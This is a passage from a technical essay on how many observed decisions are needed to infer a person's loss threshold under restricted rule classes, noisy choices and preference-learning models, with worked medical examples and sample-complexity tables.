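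**The two rules rarely disagree.** This step is ordinary learning theory. If a rule has matched many of the doctor's decisions without an error, it will probably match most of her future ones too. According to Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, Vapnik and Blumer and colleagues established the standard bound. To ensure that every rule that fits the sample disagrees with the true one in at most a fraction η of cases, it is enough to have a number of examples of order

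(d log(1/η) + log(1/δ)) / η

We cannot yet infer anything about c from this, because two people with different preferences can have rules that agree everywhere, as the example with two groups showed.

**Nearby rules also rarely disagree.** If the doctor's loss parameter were slightly higher, at c + w for some small width w, she would use the rule h_{c+w}. Because ĥ disagrees with h_c in at most a fraction η of cases, MD-smoothness guarantees that some rule h′ in Ĥ disagrees with h_{c+w} in at most a fraction (1 + αw)η of cases.

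**The doctor's marginal patients limit ĉ.** The marginal patients are the thin slice treated under h_c but not under h_{c+w}. Let P be the probability that a patient is marginal, and let r be the share of marginal patients who are having a heart attack. By the definition of p_c, P is at least p_c w. Since h_c is the best rule in H for c and h_{c+w} is the best for c + w, r must lie between c and c + w.

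Someone with loss parameter ĉ who stopped treating the slice would change her expected loss by P(r − ĉ). If ĉ is higher than r, this is a reduction, so she would prefer h_{c+w} to h_c. But the observer's explanation says that ĥ is the best rule in Ĥ for ĉ, so switching from ĥ to h′ cannot reduce her loss at all. The two switches are almost the same. Replacing a rule with one that disagrees with it in a fraction η of cases changes the expected loss by at most η, so the two changes in loss differ by at most η + (1 + αw)η = (2 + αw)η. It follows that

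ĉ ≤ r + (2 + αw)η/P ≤ c + w + (2 + αw)η/(p_c w)

**The tolerance determines η.** With w = ε/2, the right-hand side is at most c + ε if

η ≤ p_c ε² / (8 + 2αε)

The number of decisions needed is proportional to 1/η, apart from logarithmic factors, and 1/η equals (8/ε² + 2α/ε)/p_c, which gives the two terms in the theorem.

The square therefore arises because the slice contains a fraction of patients of order p_c ε, and the observer can misplace only a fraction of order ε of those. If p_c = 1 and ε = 0.01, the slice is about 1% of all patients and he can misplace about 1% of it, or roughly one patient in 10,000. An observer who knows the class knows exactly which patients belong to the slice, so he only needs to see the doctor decide about one of them.

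A similar square appears in learning theory for a different reason. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) summarises the bounds for "agnostic" learning, in which the labels may follow no rule in the class and may even be random. Agnostic learning needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples. The doctor's decisions are deterministic and follow a rule in the candidate set, so learning to predict them takes only the faster 1/η rate. Here the square appears only when the observer converts a good prediction into an estimate of c.

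Ben-David and colleagues note that a method that must output a rule from the class cannot in general avoid the log(1/η) factor in the standard bound. Hanneke removed it by taking a majority vote among many rules. The majority vote might not be the best rule in any class for any c, so an observer cannot read a loss parameter from it directly. But he knows how the records are distributed, so he could look for the candidate rule that disagrees with the vote least often. That rule would disagree with the doctor's rule at most twice as often as the vote does. The logarithm therefore matters little compared with the square.

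### When the person uses a few features of many

Medical records can contain hundreds of features, and nobody weighs them all. If the person uses at most s of the n features, the requirement grows with s log n, which is much slower than n. Laidlaw and Russell's Lemma E.1 bounds the VC dimension of the pooled optimal rules by

d ≤ 1 + 2s log₂(n + 1)

A counting argument explains the logarithm. The optimal rules for any one subset of features are nested, so if we list k patients in order of induced posterior, each rule divides the list at one of k + 1 places. There are at most (n + 1)^s subsets of up to s features, so all the subsets together can label the patients in at most (n + 1)^s × (k + 1) ways. There are 2^k possible labellings, which soon exceeds this bound as k grows. The largest k for which the rules can produce every labelling is therefore roughly the logarithm of the number of subsets.

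With an unknown weighting, the pooled rules are all the ways to divide the cases with a flat boundary, and their VC dimension is n + 1. The difference is large for long records:

| Features in the record | Bound on d if the person uses at most three | d for an unknown weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27 | 21 |
| 200 | 46 | 201 |
| 2,000 | 66 | 2,001 |

If the person uses three features, going from 20 possible features to 2,000 makes d, and hence roughly the number of decisions needed, only about two and a half times as large. The computing time grows much faster. An observer who tests subsets one by one has to go through 1,140 sets of three when there are 20 features, and about 1.3 billion when there are 2,000.

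The theorem also needs a value for α, and Lemma E.2 supplies one when the subsets are clearly different from each other. Let M be an upper limit on the density of the induced posterior, so that changing c by some amount alters the person's decision in at most M times that fraction of cases. Suppose also that the person's rule always disagrees with the rules from any rival subset in at least a fraction ζ of cases. The family is then MD-smooth with

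α = M/ζ

This is because moving from c to c′ changes her decision in at most a fraction M|c′ − c| of cases, so the minimum disagreement rises by at most that much. The minimum disagreement is at least ζ at c, so its relative increase is at most (M/ζ)|c′ − c|.

We have to measure ζ against the rival subset's optimal rules, as Definition 4.9 does, and not against every rule in its class. Suppose a doctor uses only the pulse, and the rival subset is pulse and blood pressure. The rival class contains every rule based on the pulse alone, since a rule can ignore blood pressure, so some rule in it matches her decisions exactly. But someone who considered every rule based on both signs would normally choose one that uses both, and would then decide differently from the doctor.

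When two features carry nearly the same information, ζ is small and α is large. For example, with M = 2 and ζ = 0.01, α is 200, and the α/ε term is larger for any tolerance above 0.005.

Lemma E.2 does not help with unknown weightings, because changing a weight very slightly gives a rival class whose rules are almost identical to the person's, so no positive ζ exists. The family may still be smooth enough over the relevant range of c. For example, if the cases have a symmetric, bell-shaped distribution, a slightly different weighting tilts the boundary by a small angle, and the two rules disagree only in two thin wedges beside it. The probability that a case falls in those wedges changes gradually as the boundary moves, as the condition requires. For other distributions, the observer would have to check whether the condition holds.

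### The person who sees one of two features, again

We return to the person with c = 0.4 who sees only x₁, although the probability that "yes" is correct is the average of x₁ and x₂. This time the observer does not know whether she uses x₁, x₂ or both.

MD-smoothness fails for some values of c in this example. Anyone with c below 1/4 who sees a single feature always says yes, so the two single-feature classes can be told apart only when c is above 1/4. We therefore assume the observer knows at the start that c is between 0.35 and 0.65. In that range, the optimal rule for a person who uses one set of features disagrees with every optimal rule based on another set in at least 16% of cases, so ζ = 0.16. The density of the induced posterior is never above 2, so M = 2 and α = 2/0.16 = 12.5.

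Suppose ε = δ = 0.05, so w = 0.025. Her density p_c is 2, so the slice between 0.400 and 0.425 contains 5% of cases. To keep the error in ĉ below 0.025, the observer can misplace only 0.025 × 0.05 = 0.00125 of the total. Dividing this by 2 + αw = 2.3125 gives η = 0.00054, so his rule can disagree with hers in at most one case in 1,850.

To turn η into a number of decisions, we need a version of the standard learning bound with explicit constants. *Private Everlasting Prediction* (2023) quotes one, which in the present notation is

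m = (8d log(13/η) + 4 log(2/δ)) / η

The pooled rules in this example have d = 2. They can label two cases in every possible way if one has the higher x₁ and the other has the higher x₂, but they cannot do this for any three cases. With logarithms to base 2, the bound gives about 470,000 decisions. The following table compares this with the number needed when the observer knows that she uses x₁.

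| Error in c | Decisions needed if the observer knows the class | Decisions that guarantee it if he does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 19 | 118,000 |
| 0.05 | 37 | 470,000 |
| 0.01 | 185 | 13.4 million |

At twenty decisions a day, 37 decisions take two days and 470,000 take 64 years. Most of this gap comes from the constants, because the bounds must hold for every distribution of cases and every set of rules with the same VC dimension. The last two rows show the effect of the square. Cutting the error to a fifth takes 5 times as many decisions in one column and about 29 times as many in the other.

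In this example, an observer would need far fewer than 470,000 decisions. When c is 0.4, every optimal rule based on x₂ alone or on both features disagrees with the person in at least 21% of cases. The observer therefore has a better than 99% chance of eliminating both rival explanations within the first 37 decisions, and can then use the formula for a known class.

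## Could a better method manage with fewer choices?

For the person who sees one of two features, the bound in the general theorem is 470,000 decisions, though a few dozen would be enough. Even so, no method can achieve the faster rate on every problem. Laidlaw and Russell show this by proving lower bounds on the number of decisions any method needs, however it uses the data.

### Two people who make the same decisions

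To prove a lower bound, we need to show that every method must sometimes fail. We do this by comparing two people whose preferences are too far apart for one answer to suit both, but who nearly always decide alike. This is Le Cam's two-point method. *Sample complexity of weak-signal latent-variable models* (2026) explains that an accurate estimator would also be a reliable test of which person we were watching, and no such test exists if their data look almost the same. Studying one person isn't enough, because an observer who always answers "0.2" is exactly right about a doctor with c = 0.2 without looking at any decisions.

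Suppose two doctors use all the evidence, one with c = 0.2 and the other with c = 0.301, and patients' risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The doctors disagree only about patients with risks between 20% and 30.1%, who make up 10.1% of the total. If 21 patients arrive, there is a 10.7% chance that none is in that range, in which case the observer sees the same decisions from either doctor. No answer is within 0.05 of both 0.2 and 0.301, so when this happens he is wrong about at least one of the doctors at least half the time. His overall chance of being wrong about that doctor is therefore at least half of 10.7%, or about 5.3%. So no method can guarantee an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence from 21 decisions.

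The general argument has the same steps. Choose two values of c slightly more than 2ε apart, and let the density of risks around and between them be p_c. The two doctors disagree about a fraction of patients just over 2p_c ε, so the chance that m patients include none of these is about (1 − 2p_c ε)^m. The observer fails for one of the doctors at least half of that time. Since 1 − x is at least e^(−2x) when x is below a half, his chance of failure is at least

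½ e^(−4p_c ε m)

which is above δ whenever m is less than log(1/(2δ))/(4p_c ε). Laidlaw and Russell's Theorem 4.11 states the bound with a more cautious constant. Any method needs at least

m ≥ log(1/(2δ)) / (8 p_c ε)

decisions on some problem with density p_c. Their upper bound for the same situation is log(2/δ)/(p_c ε). Both contain 1/(p_c ε), so the 1/m rate is tight up to constants. It is also tight for a known restricted class, because a person who considers every rule is a special case of one.

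A better method can still improve the constant. For δ = 0.05, the upper bound is about 13 times the lower one, whatever p_c and ε are. With evenly spread risks and a tolerance of 0.05, the upper bound is 74 decisions, but an observer who always picks the midpoint of the remaining range needs only 29 if the threshold is well away from 0 and 1. His error exceeds 0.05 only if the distances from the threshold to the nearest patient on each side differ by more than 0.1. The probability of this after m decisions is almost exactly 0.9^m, which is below 0.05 at m = 29. The two-doctor argument shows that at least 22 decisions are necessary, so little further improvement is possible.

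### Two classes that are hard to tell apart

When the observer does not know the class, the two people can also differ in which rules they consider. Laidlaw and Russell's Theorem D.1 uses this freedom to prove that any method needs a number of decisions of order

log(1/δ) / (p_c ε²)

on some problem. The proof uses two classes whose rules become more alike as ε shrinks. They are so alike that two people with clearly different values of c disagree about only a tiny fraction of cases, of order p_c ε².

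An invented example shows how this can happen. Anna and Beth each consider three rules: a strict one, a middle one and a lenient one. Out of every 100,000 cases, 97,850 are clear-cut, and both women always decide these correctly. The table gives the other 2,150.

| Kind of case | Number in 100,000 | "Yes" is correct in | Anna says yes under | Beth says yes under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper borderline | 1,000 | 505 | middle, lenient | middle, lenient |
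| Lower borderline | 1,000 | 495 | lenient | lenient |
| Rare A | 50 | 50 | all three rules | middle, lenient |
| Rare B | 50 | 25 | middle, lenient | lenient |
| Rare C | 50 | 50 | none | lenient |

If Anna moves from the strict rule to the middle one, she adds the upper borderline cases and rare B, which total 1,050 cases. "Yes" is correct in 530 of them, or 50.5%. If she moves on to the lenient rule, she adds the lower borderline cases, in which "yes" is correct 49.5% of the time. The middle rule is therefore best for her when c is between 0.495 and 0.505.

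Beth's first step adds the upper borderline cases and rare A, where "yes" is correct in 555 of 1,050 cases (52.9%). Her second step adds everything else in the table, where "yes" is correct in 570 of 1,100 cases (51.8%). So the middle rule is best for her when c is between 0.518 and 0.529.

Suppose Anna's c is 0.5 and Beth's is 0.523. Each uses her middle rule, and the two rules differ only on rare B, which is one case in 2,000. Until such a case turns up, the observer cannot tell which woman he is watching, and no answer is within 0.01 of both values. The calculation used for the two doctors shows that no method can reach that tolerance with 95% confidence in fewer than about 4,600 decisions. An observer who knew the class would need only 369, since p_c is 1 for both women.

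The example satisfies the smoothness condition that Laidlaw and Russell's upper bound requires. Whichever rule one woman uses, the closest rule in the other's class disagrees with it in exactly 50 cases out of 100,000. The minimum disagreement is therefore the same for every c. (Rare A and rare C are there to ensure this.)

We need a new example to defeat an observer with a smaller tolerance. The borderline groups can shrink in proportion to ε, because only a fraction p_c ε of cases must lie on each side of the threshold. The rare cases have to move the average of a borderline group by only about 2ε, so their share of that group can also shrink in proportion to ε. The fraction of cases that reveal the difference is therefore proportional to ε². With these adjustments, and p_c still equal to 1, the requirements are as follows.

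| Error in c | Enough if the observer knows the class | Necessary if he does not, in this example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 74 | about 180 |
| 0.01 | 369 | about 4,600 |
| 0.001 | about 3,700 | about 460,000 |

Theorem D.1 has a smaller constant, but it also separates the two situations when the tolerance is tight. With p_c = 0.1, ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, an observer who doesn't know the class needs at least about 576,000 decisions, while about 36,900 are enough for one who does. At twenty decisions a day, that is about 79 years compared with five. No better method can remove this difference, because 576,000 is a lower bound and 36,900 an upper bound. The gap shrinks as the tolerance grows, and above about 0.016 the lower bound from D.1 falls below the known-class upper bound. The two theorems alone then don't show that an observer who doesn't know the class needs more decisions, although the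 first row of the table shows that this can still happen.

### How much does a richer family cost?

D.1 uses only two classes, so it has nothing to say about an observer who must choose among hundreds. The upper bound for an unknown class grows in proportion to the VC dimension d. Laidlaw and Russell's Theorem D.2 shows that some growth with d is unavoidable, because any method needs a number of decisions of order

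√d / (p_c ε)

on some problem. The text that introduces their appendix prints this bound with ε² in the denominator, but the theorem and its proof have ε.

The misprint matters more than it might seem. The table compares the three bounds for p_c = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, with every constant and logarithmic factor set to 1 and α small enough to ignore. The larger values of d come from the earlier example of a record with 2,000 features, one for a person who uses at most three of them and one for a person who weighs them all.

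| d | Lower bound, D.1 | Lower bound, D.2 | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30,000 | 140 | 50,000 |
| 66 | 30,000 | 810 | 690,000 |
| 2,001 | 30,000 | 4,500 | 20 million |

With ε in the denominator, D.2 overtakes D.1 only when d is above about 90,000, so it gives a weaker result for any ordinary medical record. With ε² instead, it would overtake D.1 at d = 9 and would show that an observer with a long record needs far more decisions at every tolerance. That may be true, but Laidlaw and Russell have not proved it. In the last row, the real requirement could be anywhere between 30,000 and 20 million decisions, and they leave the exact rate open.

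There is some reason to expect the true figure to be close to the upper bound. In the worst case, the number of choices needed to learn to predict a person's decisions is proportional to d. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) gives the classical result that even the best possible learner has an error rate of order d/m on the hardest distribution. If the observer had to predict almost perfectly before estimating c, the number of choices needed to estimate c would also include the factor d.

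But the observer wants only one number, not the whole rule, and he might find it while still unsure how the person would decide many cases. Laidlaw and Russell's upper bound holds for every class and every c that fit the decisions, so it covers even an observer who picks the worst of them. An observer who chose more carefully among the candidates might need fewer decisions, much as the midpoint needs 29 where an arbitrary consistent estimate needs 74.

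The closest later result leaves this question open. It concerns inverse optimisation, which infers the weights in a person's objective from the options she picks in different situations, assuming she always picks the best one available. In *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization*, Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues (2026) prove that after T choices the learner can predict her next choices with an error rate of order d/T, where d is the number of weights. With 20 weights and 1,000 choices, the prediction is wrong in at most about 4.5% of new situations, with 90% confidence. They also prove a matching lower bound, so the upper and lower bounds depend on d in the same way.

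However, their theorem measures wrong predictions, and a learner can predict every choice correctly with the wrong preference. In an example from Fatemi and colleagues, the true weights are 1, −1 and 2, and the learner estimates 2, −2 and 6. Both lists lead to the same choice in every situation, although the third weight is twice the first in one and three times the first in the other. No later paper appears to have closed the gap for errors in c itself.

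### "Also tight", with two qualifications

In the well-known follow-up *Cooperative Inverse Decision Theory for Uncertain Preferences*, Robertson, Zhang and Koyejo (2023) describe these results in a way that hides both the role of the class and the gap in d. They want to speed up learning by letting a machine choose the cases, and they begin by summarising what an observer can learn without choosing them. They quote Laidlaw and Russell's theorem for a person who uses all the evidence and correctly call it tight up to constants. They then write that the analysis extends to experts with a "restricted choice set" at a rate of O(m^(−1/2)), "which is also tight".

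If the observer does not know the class, no method can improve on the 1/√m rate across all problems of this kind, because the upper bound and D.1 both grow like 1/ε² for small tolerances ε.

Considering only some rules doesn't by itself make a person slower to learn about, since the rate stays at 1/m when the observer knows the class of rules the person considers. But a reader would naturally take the sentence in Robertson and colleagues to mean that it does. If an observer who knew that a doctor ignored the ECG planned his study from that sentence, he might give up on a project that needed 36,900 decisions because he thought it needed more than half a million.

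The word "tight" applies only to how the number of decisions required for an unknown class grows as the tolerance shrinks. How that number grows with the richness of the family is still an open question, and for a long record the answer can change the number required by a factor of hundreds.

### The hardest problem changes with the tolerance

Even for an unknown class, a particular observer's error need not shrink like 1/√m, because that rate is for the worst case, and the worst case changes with the tolerance. Anna and Beth keep an observer from learning c to within 0.01, but if he goes on watching the same woman, he will eventually learn from a rare B case which of the two she is. To keep him in doubt at a tolerance of 0.001, we had to replace them with a pair who disagree in one case out of 200,000.

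Learning theorists distinguish these two kinds of rate. *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (2026) explains that a worst-case lower bound may use a different hard distribution at each sample size, whereas a lower bound for fixed problems needs one distribution that stays hard as the sample grows. The two rates can be very different. For instance, Bousquet and colleagues show that with finitely many candidate rules, the error on any fixed problem falls exponentially. Each wrong rule has a fixed error rate, so the chance that it makes no mistakes on n examples shrinks exponentially with n. The worst-case error over all problems can still fall only like 1/n, because there is always another problem on which a wrong rule makes mistakes less often and is harder to detect.

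The same reasoning shows when an observer who does not know the class regains the faster rate. This argument is not from Laidlaw and Russell, but it uses their theorems. Suppose the family of classes is fixed, and the person's rule disagrees with every optimal rule from any rival class in at least a fraction ζ of cases.

The observer first has to eliminate the rivals. By the standard learning bound, after a number of decisions of order

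(d log(1/ζ) + log(1/δ)) / ζ

every candidate rule that still fits disagrees with the person's rule in less than a fraction ζ of cases, with probability at least 1 − δ/2. No rule from a rival class can meet that description, so only her own class remains. This number does not contain ε. It is a fixed cost, which the observer pays once however precisely he wants to know c.

He can then use the theorem for a known class. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, any remaining estimate is within ε of c provided that

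m ≥ log(4/δ) / (p_c ε)

The same decisions serve both purposes, so he needs only the larger of the two numbers. The two risks of failure add up to at most δ. Once ε is small enough, the second number is larger, and the error shrinks like 1/m.

For the person with c = 0.4 who sees only x₁, the observer can eliminate the rivals after a few dozen decisions. Estimating her c to within 0.01 takes about 220 decisions in total, compared with 13.4 million under the general theorem.

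D.1 does not contradict this, because ζ differs in each of its problems. In the Anna and Beth examples, ζ is 1/2,000 for a tolerance of 0.01 and 1/200,000 for a tolerance of 0.001, so cutting the tolerance to a tenth multiplies the fixed number of choices needed by a hundred. That number is fixed for each pair of women, and the 1/√m rate describes how it grows from one pair to the next.

The 1/m rate for a known class does not speed up in the same way. Bousquet and colleagues note that, for rules with a single cut-off on a line, every learning method has some fixed distribution on which its error falls no faster than 1/n. Cut-offs can be arbitrarily close together, so there is always another one left to rule out. In inverse optimisation, Fatemi and colleagues similarly construct one problem on which every estimator in a natural group has an error rate of order d/T at every sample size. They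 have to specify the group because, on any single fixed problem, some estimator gives the right answer without using the data, like the observer who says "0.2" to everything.

Families of unknown weightings have no positive ζ, but close rivals are harmless if they imply nearly the same c. Suppose there is a number K such that any candidate whose decisions differ from the person's in a fraction η of cases has a c within Kη of hers. The standard learning bound reduces η to order d/m, apart from a logarithmic factor, so the error in c is at most of order Kd/m, which is again the faster rate.

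Such a K is reasonable to expect for a doctor who adds up points and whose patients' records are smoothly distributed, because a small change in her weighting changes her decisions and the risk of her marginal patients roughly in proportion. Anna and Beth require a large K. Moving from one to the other changes one decision in 2,000 and shifts c by 0.023, so K is at least 46. In the version for a tolerance of 0.001, changing one decision in 200,000 shifts c by about 0.0025, so K is about 500. An observer who knows how his cases are distributed can calculate K for his own family before he starts watching, and so learn whether he has to plan for the slower rate.

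## How does randomness in the choices change the rate?

If the doctor sometimes slips, there may be no value of c that fits all her decisions, so the observer has to look for the one that fits best. How fast his estimate improves depends mainly on where the slips occur. If slips are equally likely with every patient, the rate stays at 1/m, but hesitation over borderline patients can slow it to m^(−1/3).

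We first assume that the doctor uses the whole record. For a known restricted class, the same results hold with the induced posterior q_H in place of q.

### Slips that can happen with any patient

Suppose the doctor decides by her threshold but, through inattention, does the opposite with a random 10% of patients. For each candidate threshold, the observer can count how many of her decisions disagree with it, then choose the candidate with the fewest disagreements. A patient whose risk lies between the true threshold and a wrong candidate counts against the wrong one nine times out of ten. A few such patients are usually enough to rule out the wrong candidate, so the gap between the chosen threshold and the true one shrinks like 1/m, as it does without slips.

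A standard bound on the chance that slips outnumber correct decisions (a Chernoff bound) shows that it is enough to have

m ≥ log(4/δ) / (0.4 p_c ε)

For a slip probability s other than 10%, the 0.4 becomes 1 − 2√(s(1 − s)). With evenly spread risks and ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives 74 decisions for a doctor who never slips, 220 for one who slips with 10% of her patients, about 650 at 25%, and about 4,300 at 40%. The number of decisions grows without limit as s approaches a half, but for any fixed s below a half, cutting the error to a fifth takes only five times as many decisions.

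### Hesitation near the threshold

A real doctor probably slips less often with a patient at 90% risk than with one at 21%. Castro and Nowak, in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, give a reason to expect hesitation near the threshold. If the person sees each case with small measurement errors, the chance of a yes rises smoothly through one half at the threshold instead of jumping. A doctor who reads each patient's risk as slightly too high or too low would behave this way.

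Near the threshold, her chance of saying yes differs from one half by an amount proportional to |q − c|^a, where a is the noise exponent. If she slips at a constant rate, a = 0. With a = 1, halving a patient's distance from the threshold halves this difference. With a = 2, she is close to indifferent over a wide range of patients.

Comparing two doctors shows how a determines the rate. Their thresholds are a small distance w apart, and they behave identically except with patients near those thresholds. An observer who cannot tell the doctors apart cannot estimate c with an error much smaller than w.

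- The share of patients with whom the doctors behave differently is of order p_c w.
- With those patients, their chances of saying yes differ by an amount of order w^a.
- One such decision provides evidence in proportion to the square of that difference, w^(2a). (In the same way, it takes about 100 times as many tosses to detect a coin that lands heads 51% of the time as one that does so 60% of the time.)

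The evidence from m decisions is therefore of order m × p_c w × w^(2a), or p_c m w^(2a+1). The observer cannot separate the doctors until this reaches some fixed amount, so for a given p_c his error shrinks no faster than

m^(−1/(2a+1))

Ramdas, Póczos and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Active Learning With Uniform Feature Noise*, make this argument precise and give a method that attains the rate up to logarithmic factors. (They write k, and Castro and Nowak write κ, for a + 1.)

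| Noise exponent a | Error in c shrinks like | Decisions needed for a tenth of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/m | 10 times as many |
| 1/2 | 1/√m | 100 times as many |
| 1 | m^(−1/3) | 1,000 times as many |
| 2 | m^(−1/5) | 100,000 times as many |

An observer who only wants to predict the doctor's decisions learns faster than one who wants to estimate the threshold c. Castro and Nowak measure the extra share of decisions that a learner gets wrong compared with someone who knows c. For a = 1, this share shrinks like m^(−2/3), whereas the error in c shrinks like m^(−1/3). A small error in c changes the predictions for few patients, and the doctor's decisions about those patients are nearly coin flips, so the learner gets only slightly more of them wrong than someone who knows c.

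### Maximum score and the cube root

In econometrics, the m^(−1/3) rate is known from the maximum score estimator, which Charles Manski proposed in 1975 to learn how people weigh the features of a yes-or-no choice. In his model, a person says yes when a weighted sum of the features plus a random disturbance is at least zero. He assumed only that the disturbance has a median of zero whatever the features are. The person is therefore more likely to say yes than no when the weighted sum is positive, and more likely to say no when it is negative. The estimator picks the weights that agree with the most choices. If the only feature is the patient's risk, this means choosing the threshold with the fewest disagreements.

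Suppose the doctor with c = 0.2 treats 27% of patients at 15% risk, half of those at 20% and 73% of those at 25%. The observer has seen 1,000 decisions about patients with evenly spread risks. About 50 of these patients have risks between 20% and 25%, and a threshold of 0.25 matches about 12 fewer decisions than the true threshold does, give or take 7, so the observer will usually reject it. But only about 10 patients have risks between 20% and 21%. A threshold of 0.21 matches half a decision fewer on average, give or take 3, so the observer can hardly tell it from the true one.

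Over m decisions, a candidate threshold at a small distance w from this doctor's actual threshold matches on average 5mw² fewer decisions than the actual threshold does, and chance changes that gap by about √(mw). The two amounts are equal when w = (25m)^(−1/3). This is 0.034 for 1,000 decisions and 0.017 for 8,000, so halving the error takes eight times as many decisions.

Kim and Pollard (1990), in *Cube Root Asymptotics*, proved that the estimator converges at this rate and derived the distribution of its errors. According to *A Massive Data Framework for M-Estimators with Cubic-Rate* (2016), their proof requires the median condition and a smooth, bounded distribution of features. For the doctor, their result means the observer needs about 320 decisions to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, and about 40,000 to estimate it to within 0.01.

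The errors in the estimated weights do not follow a bell curve, so the usual standard errors are wrong. The ordinary bootstrap, which re-estimates the weights on resampled data, also fails (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Root-n Asymptotically Normal Maximum Score Estimation*). *Finite Sample Inference for the Maximum Score Estimand* (2019) gives a way to draw conclusions about the weights without relying on large samples.

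The cube-root rate comes partly from assuming so little about the noise. Liu and colleagues report a result by Horowitz that if the noise distribution is smooth of order s, the best possible rate is m^(−s/(2s+1)). That is m^(−1/3) for s = 1 and m^(−2/5) for s = 2, and it approaches 1/√m for very smooth noise. Methods that smooth out the sharp count of agreements can use this smoothness to converge faster.

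Liu and colleagues reach a rate of 1/√m by adding two conditions. The chance of a yes must depend on the features only through the person's weighted sum, and the average of any other weighted sum, given the person's, must be proportional to the person's. Normally distributed features centred on zero satisfy the second condition. Fitting an ordinary logistic curve then recovers the relative weights even if the noise is not logistic. However, they present the result for a cut-off at the centre of the data, and our doctor's cut-off is what we want to learn.

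### When we do not know the class either

An observer may face random answers without knowing which rules the person considers. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, settle how fast he can learn to predict her choices. ("Tsybakov noise" is the general name for answers that approach a coin flip near the boundary.) If the candidate rules have VC dimension d and the cases are evenly spread around the threshold, the extra share of choices that he gets wrong shrinks like

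((d + log(1/δ)) / m)^((a+1)/(2a+1))

The exponent is 2/3 for a = 1, as in Castro and Nowak's result. No method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. The best earlier bounds left a logarithmic gap that had been open for about twenty years.

Neither this paper nor Laidlaw and Russell's gives a rate for c in this situation, but we can combine them to get an upper bound. The share of cases in which the observer's rule differs from the person's usual decision shrinks only like (d/m)^(1/(2a+1)), because he can be wrong about many near coin flips at little cost. In Laidlaw and Russell's setting, that share has to fall to order p_c ε² before he can be sure of c to within ε. His error is therefore at most of order

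m^(−1/(4a+2))

The rate is the usual 1/√m when a = 0 and m^(−1/6) when a = 1, so in the second case cutting the error to a tenth could take a million times as many decisions. The argument works because the method of Hanneke and colleagues returns one of the candidate rules, and the observer can determine a class and a value of c from that rule.

This bound may well be too loose, because it allows for candidates such as Anna and Beth, who decide almost alike but have clearly different values of c. If candidates that decide alike always have similar values of c, the error in c shrinks as fast as the disagreement does, which for a = 1 gives the cube-root rate again.

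### Boltzmann-rational choice

Most research on learning from human preferences avoids the cube root by assuming a formula for the noise. This is usually Boltzmann-rational choice. Treating lowers the doctor's expected loss by (1 − c)q − c(1 − q), which is simply q − c, so she treats with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(q − c)))

With c = 0.2 and β = 20, this formula gives the percentages in the last example. The probability of each answer approaches 1/2 linearly, so a = 1, but an observer who knows the formula can estimate c with an error that shrinks at a rate of 1/√m.

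He can do this because the formula makes patients well away from the threshold informative. If c were slightly higher, the doctor would treat patients at 25% and at 15% a little less often. A shift of w in c changes how often she treats by an amount of order w for a fixed share of patients, whereas in the earlier argument it affected only a share of order w. The evidence from m decisions is then of order mw², so the error shrinks like 1/√m. With evenly spread risks, the standard error is close to 1/√(βm), and having to estimate β from the same decisions hardly changes it.

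The table compares four observers who want 95% confidence. The first two columns of results are guarantees, and the last two are approximations for large samples.

| Error in c | No slips | Slips with 10% of patients | Hesitation, formula unknown (maximum score) | Hesitation, formula known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 74 | 220 | 320 | 80 |
| 0.01 | 369 | 1,100 | 40,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.001 | 3,700 | 11,000 | 40 million | 200,000 |

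The last two columns describe the same doctor making the same decisions. At twenty decisions a day, the observer needs about three months to reach an error of 0.01 if he knows the formula, and five and a half years if he relies on maximum score. But if the formula is wrong, for example because the doctor's β varies with her attention, the faster estimate can converge to the wrong value.

### Many features and many options

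Developers who train language models on human feedback have to learn many weights at once. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give the standard baseline. The reward of a response is a weighted sum of d known features, and a person compares two responses at a time under the Bradley–Terry model. The learner picks the weights that make the observed choices most likely (the maximum likelihood estimate). If the comparisons cover all the features, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error is at most

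C √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² m))

where C is a constant and γ depends on how predictable the choices can be. The bound is on the parameter, in the sense that it measures how far the estimated weights are from the true ones. But it counts an error in the weights only to the extent that it changes the reward differences between the pairs people compared. An error in the weight of a feature that hardly varies within those pairs hardly counts.

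So a small error by this measure does not guarantee good decisions. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four options in which a system that picks the option with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it learns from. Some option is too rare in the data for its estimate to be reliable, and the system may choose it because the estimate happens to be too high. If the system lowers its estimates for options that rarely appear in the data, its loss falls like 1/√m.

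More comparisons from the same fixed source do not change the rate. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves that any learner restricted to such data needs, in the worst case, on the order of 1/ε² comparisons to learn the weights to within an error of ε. This number is multiplied by a coverage factor, which is large when the compared responses give little information about the ones a well-trained model would give. The factor can grow exponentially with the range of the rewards. A learner that keeps drawing new comparisons from its updated model can beat the 1/ε² rate.

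A person can also rank K options. In the Plackett–Luce model, she picks her first choice from all K by the Boltzmann formula, then her second from the remaining K − 1, and so on. Zhu and colleagues analyse two ways of using m such rankings. One maximises the likelihood of the whole ranking. The other, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, splits each ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and treats them as separate comparisons. Both have errors of order √(d/m) when K is fixed.

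Unlike the bound for the second method, the bound for the first contains a factor of K², which is 49 for seven options. Zhu and colleagues suspect that their analysis of the first method is too loose, because that method is the more accurate of the two in large samples. A ranking probably provides more information than a single comparison, but these bounds do not show how much more.

The number of features matters less if the person cares about only a few. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, assume that only k of the d weights differ from zero, without saying which. They measure the squared error in the same reward differences and prove that its best possible rate is

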